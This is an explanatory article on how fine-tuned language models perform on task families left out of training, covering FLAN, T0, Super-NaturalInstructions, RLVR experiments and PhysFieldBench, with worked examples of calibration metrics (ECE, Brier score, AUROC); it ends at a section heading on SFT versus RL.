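# How fine-tuned models perform on unseen kinds of task, and why their accuracy and calibration can fail there

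## What do "unseen task family" and "calibration" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a broad mass of writing, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen tasks. People go on to use the finished model for many other tasks. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on mathematics problems and quiz questions, and a user might then ask it to check a contract. The model's skill can carry over to the contract without the reliability of its confidence doing so, or the reverse, so the two need separate measurements. Reliable confidence matters most to a user who cannot check the answer.

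### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the network learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Meta's OPT models, for instance, have from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and learned from 180 billion tokens. The resulting model, called a base model, continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

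Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on instructions paired with given answers. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, fine-tuned OPT on more than 1,500 tasks by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta(t_{ij} \mid s_i, t_{i,<j}),$$

where $s_i$ is the instruction with its input, $t_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of the given answer and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The sum runs over answer tokens only, so the model learns to reproduce answers and gets no credit for predicting the instruction.

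In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answer instead of imitating an example, usually after written-out reasoning, and a checker compares that answer with the known result. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*), so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely.

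### How new is a new task?

Researchers use "unseen" for several degrees of novelty. Take a model fine-tuned to decide whether the film reviews in one dataset are positive or negative. A test can then move away from the training data by steps:

1. New examples of a trained task: other reviews from the same dataset.
2. A new dataset for a trained task: hotel reviews from another website, with the same question.
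3. A new task in a trained family: picking out which feature of a phone a reviewer dislikes.
4. A new family: translation, or deciding whether one sentence implies another.

Iyer and colleagues built their evaluation around such a ladder. They sorted 1,991 tasks into more than 100 categories and tested on new examples of trained tasks, new tasks from trained categories, and categories excluded entirely from training. Because they use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably, their scheme combines the two middle steps above.

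Only the last step gives an unseen task family in the strict sense. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced the fine-tuned model FLAN, explicitly set this standard. Some earlier work had called a dataset unseen if that dataset did not appear in training, but for FLAN, nothing from the same cluster of related tasks could appear either. Someone still has to decide which tasks are related. When the researchers tested FLAN on whether one sentence implies another, they also removed paraphrase tasks from training because the two kinds of task are closely related.

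Some work still uses "unseen" in the looser sense. *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength* (2026) reports results on ten "unseen" Chinese-language tasks, but acknowledges that their broad types can overlap with those in training. For example, one training dataset, CMNLI, and one test dataset, OCNLI, both involve judging whether one sentence implies another. A good score on such a test is evidence about the second step of the ladder, but little evidence about the fourth.

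"Unseen" means only that the task family was left out of fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains translations, summaries and exam questions with their answers, so a base model may already have some skill in an unseen family. Zero-shot testing, which gives the model an instruction but no solved examples, does not remove any skill gained in pretraining.

### Changed inputs and changed rules

The ladder orders tests by how a person would describe the task. Statisticians describe the same distance through the data. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. With $x$ for the input and $y$ for the right answer, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs $p(x)$ change and the rule $p(y \mid x)$ stays, from concept shift, where the rule itself changes.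 (They add label shift, a change in how often each answer occurs.)

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, includes an example of changed inputs. A model learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is tested on photographs from North America. The plant varieties, light and planting density differ, but the definition of a wheat head stays the same. Yang and colleagues give an example of a changed rule. When asked which club the footballer Lionel Messi plays for, a model trained on text from before 2023 may name Paris Saint-Germain, although the right answer to the same question has become Inter Miami.

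A new task family often changes both the inputs and the rule that maps them to outputs, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classes as full shift. For language models, the distinction depends partly on what counts as the input. Suppose a model has learned to label a review as positive and now has to translate it. If $x$ is the review, the rule has changed. If $x$ is the review together with its instruction, the rule is still "do what the instruction asks" and only the inputs are new. The second description is more natural for a model that takes instructions, and it gives a reason to expect transfer.

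The distinction has practical consequences, because different causes of a drop call for different repairs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split a rise in error into parts. Let $P$ be the training data, $Q$ the new data and $S$ a distribution over inputs that are common in both. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average error on input $x$ under the old rule and $R_Q(x)$ its error under the new one. Then

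$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The motivating example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people who were already hard to classify in West Virginia (the first bracket), in which case reweighting the old data can help. People with the same characteristics may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland (the middle term), which calls for new labels or new variables. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia (the last bracket), in which case someone has to collect data on them.

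The middle term can only be estimated from inputs that occur in both the training data and the new data. Datasets from two American states have many inputs in common, but translation requests and film-review questions share almost none. For a truly new task family, the method therefore has few shared inputs to use, and it is hard to tell whether the rule has changed or the inputs are just unfamiliar.

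### Where a confidence comes from

Confidence is the probability that a model, or a component attached to it, assigns to an answer being correct. Researchers obtain it in three main ways.

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as answers get longer, so many researchers average over tokens instead, as Damani and colleagues do with the tokens of the final answer. A low score may reflect wording more than doubt, because different phrasings of the same fact share the probability between them. And when a model reasons in writing, the written reasoning usually determines the answer before the final line, so the answer tokens are nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

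A separate predictor is a second model trained on past answers, each marked right or wrong, to estimate the chance that a new answer is right. It can be another full language model that reads the question and answer, or a small classifier that uses the first model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while answering. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier of this kind. Both types of predictor need marked answers, which are scarce for a new task family.

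Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes out, such as "85%" or "most probably". Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* that it works even when a user can see only the model's text. Sampling several answers and counting how often they agree also works in that case, and some researchers use it as a further signal. The written numbers tend to cluster. When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three models for their confidence on mathematics questions, fewer than 5% of responses gave a value below 0.5.

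### Three scores, worked out on ten answers

Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, among all answers with confidence $q$, the share $q$ is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q.$$

Nobody can check this for every possible $q$ with finite data, so expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

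where acc is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf the mean confidence there. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them correct, with the confidences below. The bins are ten equal intervals from 0 to 1.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

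The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.19, but that number depends on how the predictions are binned. With two bins, split at 0.5, the overconfidence at 0.95 partly cancels the underconfidence at 0.65, and ECE falls to 0.11. No choice of bins can lower it further, because ECE is never less than the difference between mean confidence (0.71) and overall accuracy (0.60).

ECE also depends on which bin a value on the edge between two bins is assigned to. Suppose the wrong answer at 0.95 had instead come with a probability of exactly 0.9. With ten bins, ECE is then 0.215 if 0.9 belongs to the bin below and 0.185 if it belongs to the bin above. This matters in practice because models often give round numbers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test on medical examination questions and case descriptions, states its rule for edge values because GPT-6 Sol and several other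 models often gave probabilities exactly on an edge.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

For the ten answers, the group at 0.95 contributes $3(0.05)^2 + (0.95)^2 = 0.91$, the group at 0.65 contributes $3(0.35)^2 + (0.65)^2 = 0.79$, and the two wrong answers at 0.35 contribute $2(0.35)^2 = 0.245$. The total is 1.945, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.1945.

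The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the report is $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. The leftover term $p(1-p)$ deserves attention when comparing task families. A perfectly honest 0.9 on every answer in an easy family scores 0.09, and a perfectly honest 0.6 in a harder one scores 0.24. A worse Brier score on the harder family may therefore come from the difficulty and not from any fault in the confidence.

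AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. For $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

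$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \Big(\mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big).$$

Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.95 ties with three correct ones and beats the rest, for 1.5 points. The wrong answer at 0.65 loses to three and ties with three, for 4.5. Each wrong answer at 0.35 loses to all six, for 12 together. That makes 18 out of 24, or 0.75. (The rheumatology study declined to estimate AUROC with fewer than five errors, and by that rule ten answers with four errors are good for arithmetic only.)

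Only the order of the confidences enters AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on it for that reason, since stated confidence may rank answers sensibly on a distorted scale. But the three scores can disagree badly, as other confidences for the same ten answers show:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
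| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if wrong | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.001 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |

The constant 0.6 is the overall accuracy. All ten answers land in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so ECE is zero. Every correct answer ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is one half. The same holds for any accuracy and any number of answers when the constant equals the accuracy. Subramani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both warn that ECE can be zero even when confidence gives no information about which answers to trust. The zero ECE also may not carry over to a new task family. If accuracy falls to 0.4 there and the constant stays at 0.6, ECE rises from 0 to 0.2.

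The third row, also an example from Subramani and colleagues, has the worst ECE of the first three but is by far the most useful. A user who accepts answers with confidence above 0.5 makes no mistakes, but one who requires 0.9 accepts nothing, so the scale of the confidences still matters. The last row is based on a warning in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) that AUROC can be perfect even when no confidence exceeds 0.001.

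Real systems show the same disagreement. Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLVR on a question-answering dataset and scored several kinds of confidence on the same answers, 63.0% of which were correct. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Answer-token probability was about as badly calibrated (0.36) but ranked the answers far better, with an AUROC of 0.72. Confidence from a separate language model trained to predict correctness had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. Calling a model "well calibrated" is therefore incomplete without naming the source of the confidence.

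### Seen against unseen, and before against after

A fine-tuned model may do worse on unseen tasks than on the tasks it trained on simply because the unseen tasks are harder. The gap therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning failed to transfer or did harm. Measuring the effect of fine-tuning requires comparing the model's performance on the same tasks before and after it.

Damani and colleagues ran an experiment that allows both comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. Confidence here means the confidence that the model states in its output.

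| | HotpotQA (trained) | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, base model | 39.7% | 53.3% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 63.0% | 53.9% |
| ECE, base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| ECE after RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 |

RLVR raised accuracy by 23.3 points on HotpotQA but by only 0.6 points on the other datasets (last column). After training, the model is 9.1 points less accurate on these unseen datasets than on HotpotQA (second row), although training did not lower its accuracy on them. Comparing only the trained model's seen and unseen accuracy hides the fact that the base model was 13.6 points more accurate on the other datasets than on HotpotQA.

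After RLVR, ECE improved on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, but got worse on average across the other datasets, from 0.40 to 0.46. ECE and the Brier score both equal the error rate in each column (0.37 and 0.46, to two decimals), and AUROC is 0.50. A model that states close to 100% confidence after every answer would produce these figures. If so, ECE improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, and the model did not learn to judge which of its answers were right. The average in the last column combines tasks at different distances from HotpotQA, since trivia questions closely resemble it and mathematics problems do not.

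*WILDS* proposes a different control for difficulty. If wheat heads are harder to find in North American fields, a model will do worse there even if it was trained on North American photographs. The benchmark compares a model trained only on European fields with one whose training data included some of the new fields, using the same test photographs for both. The scores were 49.6% and 63.3%, so the shift itself lowered accuracy by about 14 points. This comparison measures how much accuracy is lost by not training on the new data, while a before-and-after comparison measures how fine-tuning changed performance. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

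An untuned model also helps gauge how difficult the test examples are. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) built small fine-tuned models for phones and tested them on fresh examples of the trained tasks, the lowest step of the ladder. Most scores were lower than on the examples used to choose the models. On intent classification and grammar correction, the untuned model's scores fell just as much, so the fresh examples were harder. On function calling and two other tasks, the tuned models' scores fell by about 0.036 while the untuned model's barely changed, so the drop came from tuning and selection.

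Before-and-after comparisons also have a weakness, because a base model can fail for trivial reasons. In the same study, the untuned model scored 0.000 on biomedical entity extraction and the tuned model scored 0.828. The task has a strict output format, so the zero probably reflects wrongly formatted answers more than ignorance of medicine. If so, some of the gain came from better formatting. The comparison is fairer when the base model's prompt includes a few solved examples that show what an answer should look like.

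## How well do fine-tuned models perform on task families left out of training?

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction. Three projects in 2021 and 2022 (FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions) tested whether it improves a model's performance on task families left out of training, and all three reported that it does. The size of the reported gain depends heavily on which model the researchers chose for comparison and how they prompted it.

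### FLAN against its own base model

The FLAN researchers started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. For each cluster they wanted to test, they fine-tuned a separate model on data that excluded that cluster.

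In the best-known result, FLAN beat the zero-shot scores of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For each dataset, FLAN used the template that had worked best on a separate set of examples. But GPT-3 differs from FLAN in more than fine-tuning, so LaMDA-PT is the better control. The table gives some of the scores from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. Few-shot means that the prompt contained up to ten solved examples. The last column shows a model trained on the task itself, in most rows a much smaller one. Scores are percentages, except for translation, which is scored from 0 to 100 with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

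| Test | Base model, zero-shot | Base model, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 45.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (ANLI, round 1) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 57.4 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 | 90.4 |
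| What does a pronoun refer to? (DPR) | 54.6 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 84.8 |

On the tasks in the first three rows, the base model does about as well as FLAN once its prompt contains a few solved examples, even though FLAN's zero-shot scores are much higher than the base model's. The base model could already translate, judge a review and recall trivia, and fine-tuning mainly got it to do so on request. When instructed to translate "The dog runs." into French, for example, the base model, LaMDA-PT, continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

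In the lower three rows, solved examples recover less of the gain or none of it. On ANLI, a dataset written to trip up earlier models, five examples did not help the base model, while FLAN gained 8 points. That is better evidence of a new skill, although the base model was given prompts optimised for GPT-3 without any adjustment. FLAN still scored 10 points below a model trained on ANLI. Its gap to trained models was more than 20 points on paraphrases and pronouns, and 41 points (51.1% against 92.2%) on MNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

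Some of the gains are also small compared with the variation caused by how the instruction is worded. On RTE, another dataset in the same family, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, but the standard deviation across FLAN's instruction templates was 7.9 points. Solved examples still helped after tuning, raising FLAN's MNLI score from 51.1% to 60.8%, so the instruction alone did not bring out everything the model could do.

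Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already consisted of continuing a text. On seven tests of common sense and pronouns, FLAN beat its base model on only three. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a paragraph, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. This is consistent with much of FLAN's benefit coming from better responses to instructions, which a completion task barely needs. FLAN still failed to follow some instructions. It did not return the second word of a sentence when asked, and when told to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

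### T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions

T0, from October 2021, applied the same idea to a much smaller model. It is a fine-tuned version of T5, which has 11 billion parameters and uses an encoder to process the input and a decoder to write the output (LaMDA-PT has only a decoder). *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 often outperformed models many times its size. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), a survey, says these models were up to 16 times T0's size (about the size of GPT-3) on standard datasets and up to six times its size on part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks meant to be hard for language models.

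A smaller model that outperforms a larger one is useful to anyone who pays to run models. The comparison that measures what fine-tuning contributed is between T0 and T5.

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition and, usually, examples of good and bad answers. By their count, the prompt collection used for T0 had 176 tasks. They reserved twelve categories for testing, with 154 tasks (119 in English and 35 in other languages). Because two tasks can draw on the same source dataset, they also removed every training task that shared a source with a test task. That left 757 training tasks for the English test.

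The resulting model, Tk-Instruct, was again an 11-billion-parameter T5. On the English test tasks, it scored 9.9 ROUGE-L points higher than InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. A multilingual version beat InstructGPT by 13.3 points on the test tasks in other languages. Human judges rated Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference in 77% of cases.

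The 9.9-point margin over InstructGPT does not measure the gain from fine-tuning T5, because InstructGPT was also fine-tuned, on different data. Part of the margin may also come from style. Tk-Instruct learned from datasets whose answers resemble the test references, and ROUGE-L gives higher scores to answers that resemble those references. Wang and colleagues point out that copying the input scores well on tasks such as grammar correction, where the right answer repeats most of the input. The main test was also not strictly zero-shot, since each prompt contained two solved examples along with the task definition.

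### How many training tasks, and which ones

Wang and colleagues found that training on more diverse tasks and using a larger model each improved results on unseen tasks. The FLAN paper examined diversity more closely by adding task clusters to the training mixture one at a time.

They held out three clusters for testing: deciding whether one sentence implies another, answering factual questions without a source text, and common-sense reasoning. They also excluded two of the remaining nine clusters from training because they were too similar to the test clusters: paraphrase detection, which they had also kept separate from implication in the main tests, and reading comprehension that requires common sense. That left seven clusters for training. The first model trained on the largest, summarisation, which has eleven datasets. The next trained on the two largest, and so on up to all seven.

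Average performance on the three held-out clusters rose with each cluster added to training except sentiment analysis, which contributed almost nothing. Performance was still rising at seven clusters, so more might have helped. The experiment cannot rank the clusters, as *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* acknowledges. They were added in one fixed order, and a cluster added after several others may have less left to contribute, so sentiment analysis might have looked more useful if it had been added first.

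Each new cluster also brought new datasets, so the number of clusters and the number of datasets grew together. To separate their effects, the researchers kept all seven clusters and changed only the number of datasets in each. Going from one dataset per cluster to four, where a cluster had that many, improved the held-out average by almost 10%. Adding datasets therefore helped even when they brought no new kinds of task.

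In the FLAN experiments, wording each dataset with ten templates instead of one made little difference when each cluster had one dataset, and none when it had four. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten templates to keep the model from overfitting to one phrasing. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, which reports the T0 experiments, instead stresses the importance of many diverse prompts. T0's developers say their prompts were more varied than FLAN's, and T0 was also about twelve times smaller. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The FLAN researchers suggest that a larger model may be less prone to overfitting to a single phrasing.

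With the same three clusters held out, the FLAN researchers tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models' performance on the held-out clusters but made the three smaller models worse. The researchers suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' entire capacity, while the larger models had room to also learn how to follow instructions in general.

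That explanation remains a conjecture, and 8 billion parameters is not a general threshold. In an earlier study, which *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* discusses, a model of 140 million parameters improved on unseen tasks after training on instructions with solved examples. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters have since improved on unseen tasks in experiments described below. Still, the FLAN result shows that tuning on many tasks can harm performance on others, so a developer of a small model needs to test for this.

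### Three ways in which an "unseen" family can be familiar

A model may have already seen test examples from a held-out task during pretraining. To check for this, the FLAN researchers removed test examples that shared a sequence of roughly 13 words with the pretraining text and scored the model on the remaining, clean examples. Some datasets overlapped almost entirely with the pretraining text, including ANLI round 1, where only 14 of 1,000 examples were clean. In 97.3% of the overlapping cases, however, the shared text was in the background passage, taken from Wikipedia, rather than the statement the model had to judge. Apart from four datasets with almost no clean examples, only two scored more than 1% lower on the clean part. Both were completion tasks, where having seen the full sentence would reveal the answer.

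The check makes it unlikely that memorised test items explain FLAN's results, but it cannot detect a skill learned from other pretraining examples. LaMDA-PT, for instance, presumably learned to translate from the roughly 10% of its pretraining text that was not in English. The few-shot column in the table above is a better guide to such skills because it shows what the model could do before fine-tuning.

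The second way is similarity to the training tasks. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, studied it by testing a model on unseen tasks at frequent intervals during tuning, instead of only at the end. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on three collections of tasks, including those behind T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions. On the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, scores for matching the reference answer rose from about 15 to over 35 within ten training steps (160 examples). On all three collections, the loss on unseen tasks (which is higher when the model assigns the right answer a lower probability) reached its lowest point in under 50 steps.

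A model can hardly learn a dozen new skills from 160 examples, but it can learn to answer briefly and in the expected form, which improves both the matching scores and the loss. He et al. prefer loss because it fluctuates less, but loss doesn't distinguish better form from better content either.

They then trained on 1,600 tasks from a third collection, Flan-mini, in different orders and tracked the loss on 255 unseen tasks. When the training tasks came in random order or in rotation, the loss followed much the same course. But when the examples were grouped by task, something in the data made the loss on some test tasks drop suddenly, in three illustrated cases at steps 150, 400 and 450.

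To find out what, He and colleagues converted every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}.$$

The score for a batch of training data combined its average similarity to the test set with a measure based on the extreme case. Loss dropped suddenly when the model reached examples that closely resembled the test set, and putting such examples early in training improved generalisation sooner. He et al. conclude that the generalisation is not truly zero-shot, because the model generalises from individual training examples to similar test examples, regardless of the task labels people have given them.

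That conclusion may be too strong for whole families. For the ordering experiments, the researchers split Flan-mini's tasks into training and test sets at random. A test task could therefore have close relatives in training, so the experiment belongs on the third step of the ladder (a new task in a trained family), not the fourth. It is unsurprising that those relatives help most. The study still shows that a task labeled "unseen" may be close to the training data.

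A shared answer format is the third way. For classification tasks, FLAN's prompts ended with a list of the permitted answers. A model that has learned to pick from such a list in sentiment analysis can do the same when asked whether one sentence implies another. Its score will improve even if it is no better at recognizing implication, because it no longer gives unusable answers. Wang and colleagues had Tk-Instruct write its answers freely, without listed options, which they consider closer to real use. Their default prompt showed the answer format through solved examples.

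### A test from 2026: reading physical fields

The tasks used in 2021 and 2022 were mostly long-established language tests. *PhysFieldBench* (Ma, Weng and colleagues, 2026) covers a subject in which current models are still weak, so they had less of the skill before fine-tuning. Its 24 tasks ask multiple-choice questions about images of physical fields, which are quantities such as pressure or velocity that vary across space. For example, a model might see the air pressure on two aircraft and have to say which has more drag.

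Ma and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an 8-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. Its developers had already fine-tuned it for reasoning, so it was not a base model. Ma and colleagues trained it on 18 of the tasks, with 250 examples per task, and held out six. In the first experiment, they trained it to output only the letter of the correct option.

They adjust accuracy for guessing. If a task has $K$ options and the model's accuracy is $a$, its score is

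$$s = 100 \times \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

so guessing gives 0 on average and perfect accuracy gives 100. A negative score is worse than guessing.

Training on answers raised the average score on the 18 trained tasks from −8.1 to 58.2. On the six held-out tasks, the average rose from −4.7 to 16.2, a gain less than a third as large. For a question with two options, a score of 16.2 means answering correctly 58% of the time.

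Part of the held-out gain may have come from learning the answer format. Every task requires a single-letter answer, and Ma and colleagues count an unreadable or unfinished response as wrong. On one two-option task, the starting model was right only 15% of the time, below the 50% that guessing would give. Either it had the comparison backwards or many of its responses were unusable. Learning only to guess with a valid letter would have raised the held-out average from −4.7 to about 0.

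Transfer was uneven across the individual tasks. The third column of scores comes from a second training route, described later. The fourth comes from a small vision model trained separately on 250 examples of each task, including the held-out ones.

| Held-out task | Close relative in training | Before training | After answer training | After reasoning and RL | Vision model trained on the task |
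|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two main mechanisms, one-dimensional field | Same question in two dimensions | −14 | 44 | 34 | 70 |
| Strength of diffusion, two dimensions | Same question in one dimension | 10 | −5 | 35 | 25 |
| Drag of aircraft | Drag of cars | −32 | 16 | 32 | 100 |
| Lift of aircraft | Lift of cars | −20 | 8 | 20 | 92 |
| Reynolds number, moving cylinder | Same question, stationary cylinder | 0 | −10 | 35 | 95 |
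| Cyclone growth, Indian Ocean and southern hemisphere | Same question, Atlantic and western Pacific | 28 | 44 | 44 | 72 |
| Average | | −4.7 | 16.2 | 33.3 | 75.7 |

(The Reynolds number describes how strongly a fluid's inertia outweighs its viscosity.)

Each of the six has a close relative among the trained tasks, so they test the middle steps of the ladder, but answer training often failed to transfer even there. The model reached a perfect score at comparing diffusion, the spread of a substance or heat, in one-dimensional fields. On the same comparison in two dimensions, its score fell from 10 to −5. A plausible reason is that the images look different. The one-dimensional task shows a whole process in a single picture with time running downwards, while the two-dimensional task shows twenty snapshots in a grid. The model may have learned a feature of the first kind of picture instead of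 something about diffusion.

Difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The vision model averaged 75.7 on the held-out tasks and 68.6 on the trained ones, so the held-out tasks were, if anything, slightly easier for a model trained on them directly. Its held-out score also gives an estimate of how much the answer-trained model could still improve on those tasks. The answer-trained model scored 59 points lower than the vision model on the held-out tasks, compared with 10 points lower on the tasks it was trained on.

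More examples of the same tasks did not close the distance:

| Training examples | Trained tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 900 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| 2,250 | 52.6 | 25.8 |
| 4,500 | 58.2 | 16.2 |

The last doubling of training examples raised the score on trained tasks by about 6 points and lowered it on held-out tasks by nearly 10. The drop could mean that the model was fitting the trained tasks more narrowly, or it could be noise. The held-out tasks have only 290 questions in total, so each held-out average has a standard error of between 5 and 6 points, and each row of the table comes from one training run. The table does rule out a large benefit to held-out tasks from the extra examples. This is compatible with FLAN's results, because FLAN's gains came from adding datasets and clusters, while here the number of tasks stayed at 18 and only the number of examples grew.

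The second training route did better on held-out tasks. Ma and colleagues started again from the same Qwen model and trained it on 1,012 explanations that one AI model had generated and another had rewritten in a fixed structure. The trained model scored 28.7 on trained tasks and 22.3 on held-out ones. They then applied reinforcement learning on 2,000 more examples from the trained tasks, rewarding the model for choosing the right option, and the scores rose to 45.4 and 33.3. Noise could produce the 11-point rise on held-out tasks, but it is a less likely explanation because all six of those tasks improved.

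Reinforcement learning gave twice the score of answer training on held-out tasks but a lower score on the trained tasks. Ma and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the training method alone, because the two approaches also differ in the amount and content of the data and in whether the model reasons before answering.

Before reinforcement learning, at least one of eight sampled answers was right for 87.8% of the held-out questions. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim of further potential, because five of the six tasks have only two options. Someone guessing at random eight times would include the right letter for about 95% of the questions.

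The specially trained 8-billion-parameter model still scored below some large general models on the six held-out tasks. It averaged 33.3, while GPT-5.5, the best overall of the twelve large general models that Ma and colleagues tested, averaged 41.8 without training on the benchmark. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 34.5. Newer models were not reliably better. Across all 24 tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.9 and the later Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 24.7.

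The high scores suggest that broad training can prepare a model for unfamiliar tasks better than narrow practice on closely related ones. But they don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because GPT-5.5 also differs from the smaller model in size and pretraining. OpenAI has not published the tasks it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether questions about pressure on an aircraft were new to the model. They also have no version from before fine-tuning to compare it with.

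## Does reinforcement learning carry over to new tasks better than supervised fine-tuning?

The physical-field experiment could not separate the effect of the training method from that of the training data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) more directly, using the same starting model and equal computation for both. Later experiments only partly support the paper's title, which became a common summary of how the two methods differ. SFT can transfer widely when a strong base model is trained for long enough on examples of good reasoning, and RL often transfers little to a new kind of environment.

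### A card game and a walk through a city

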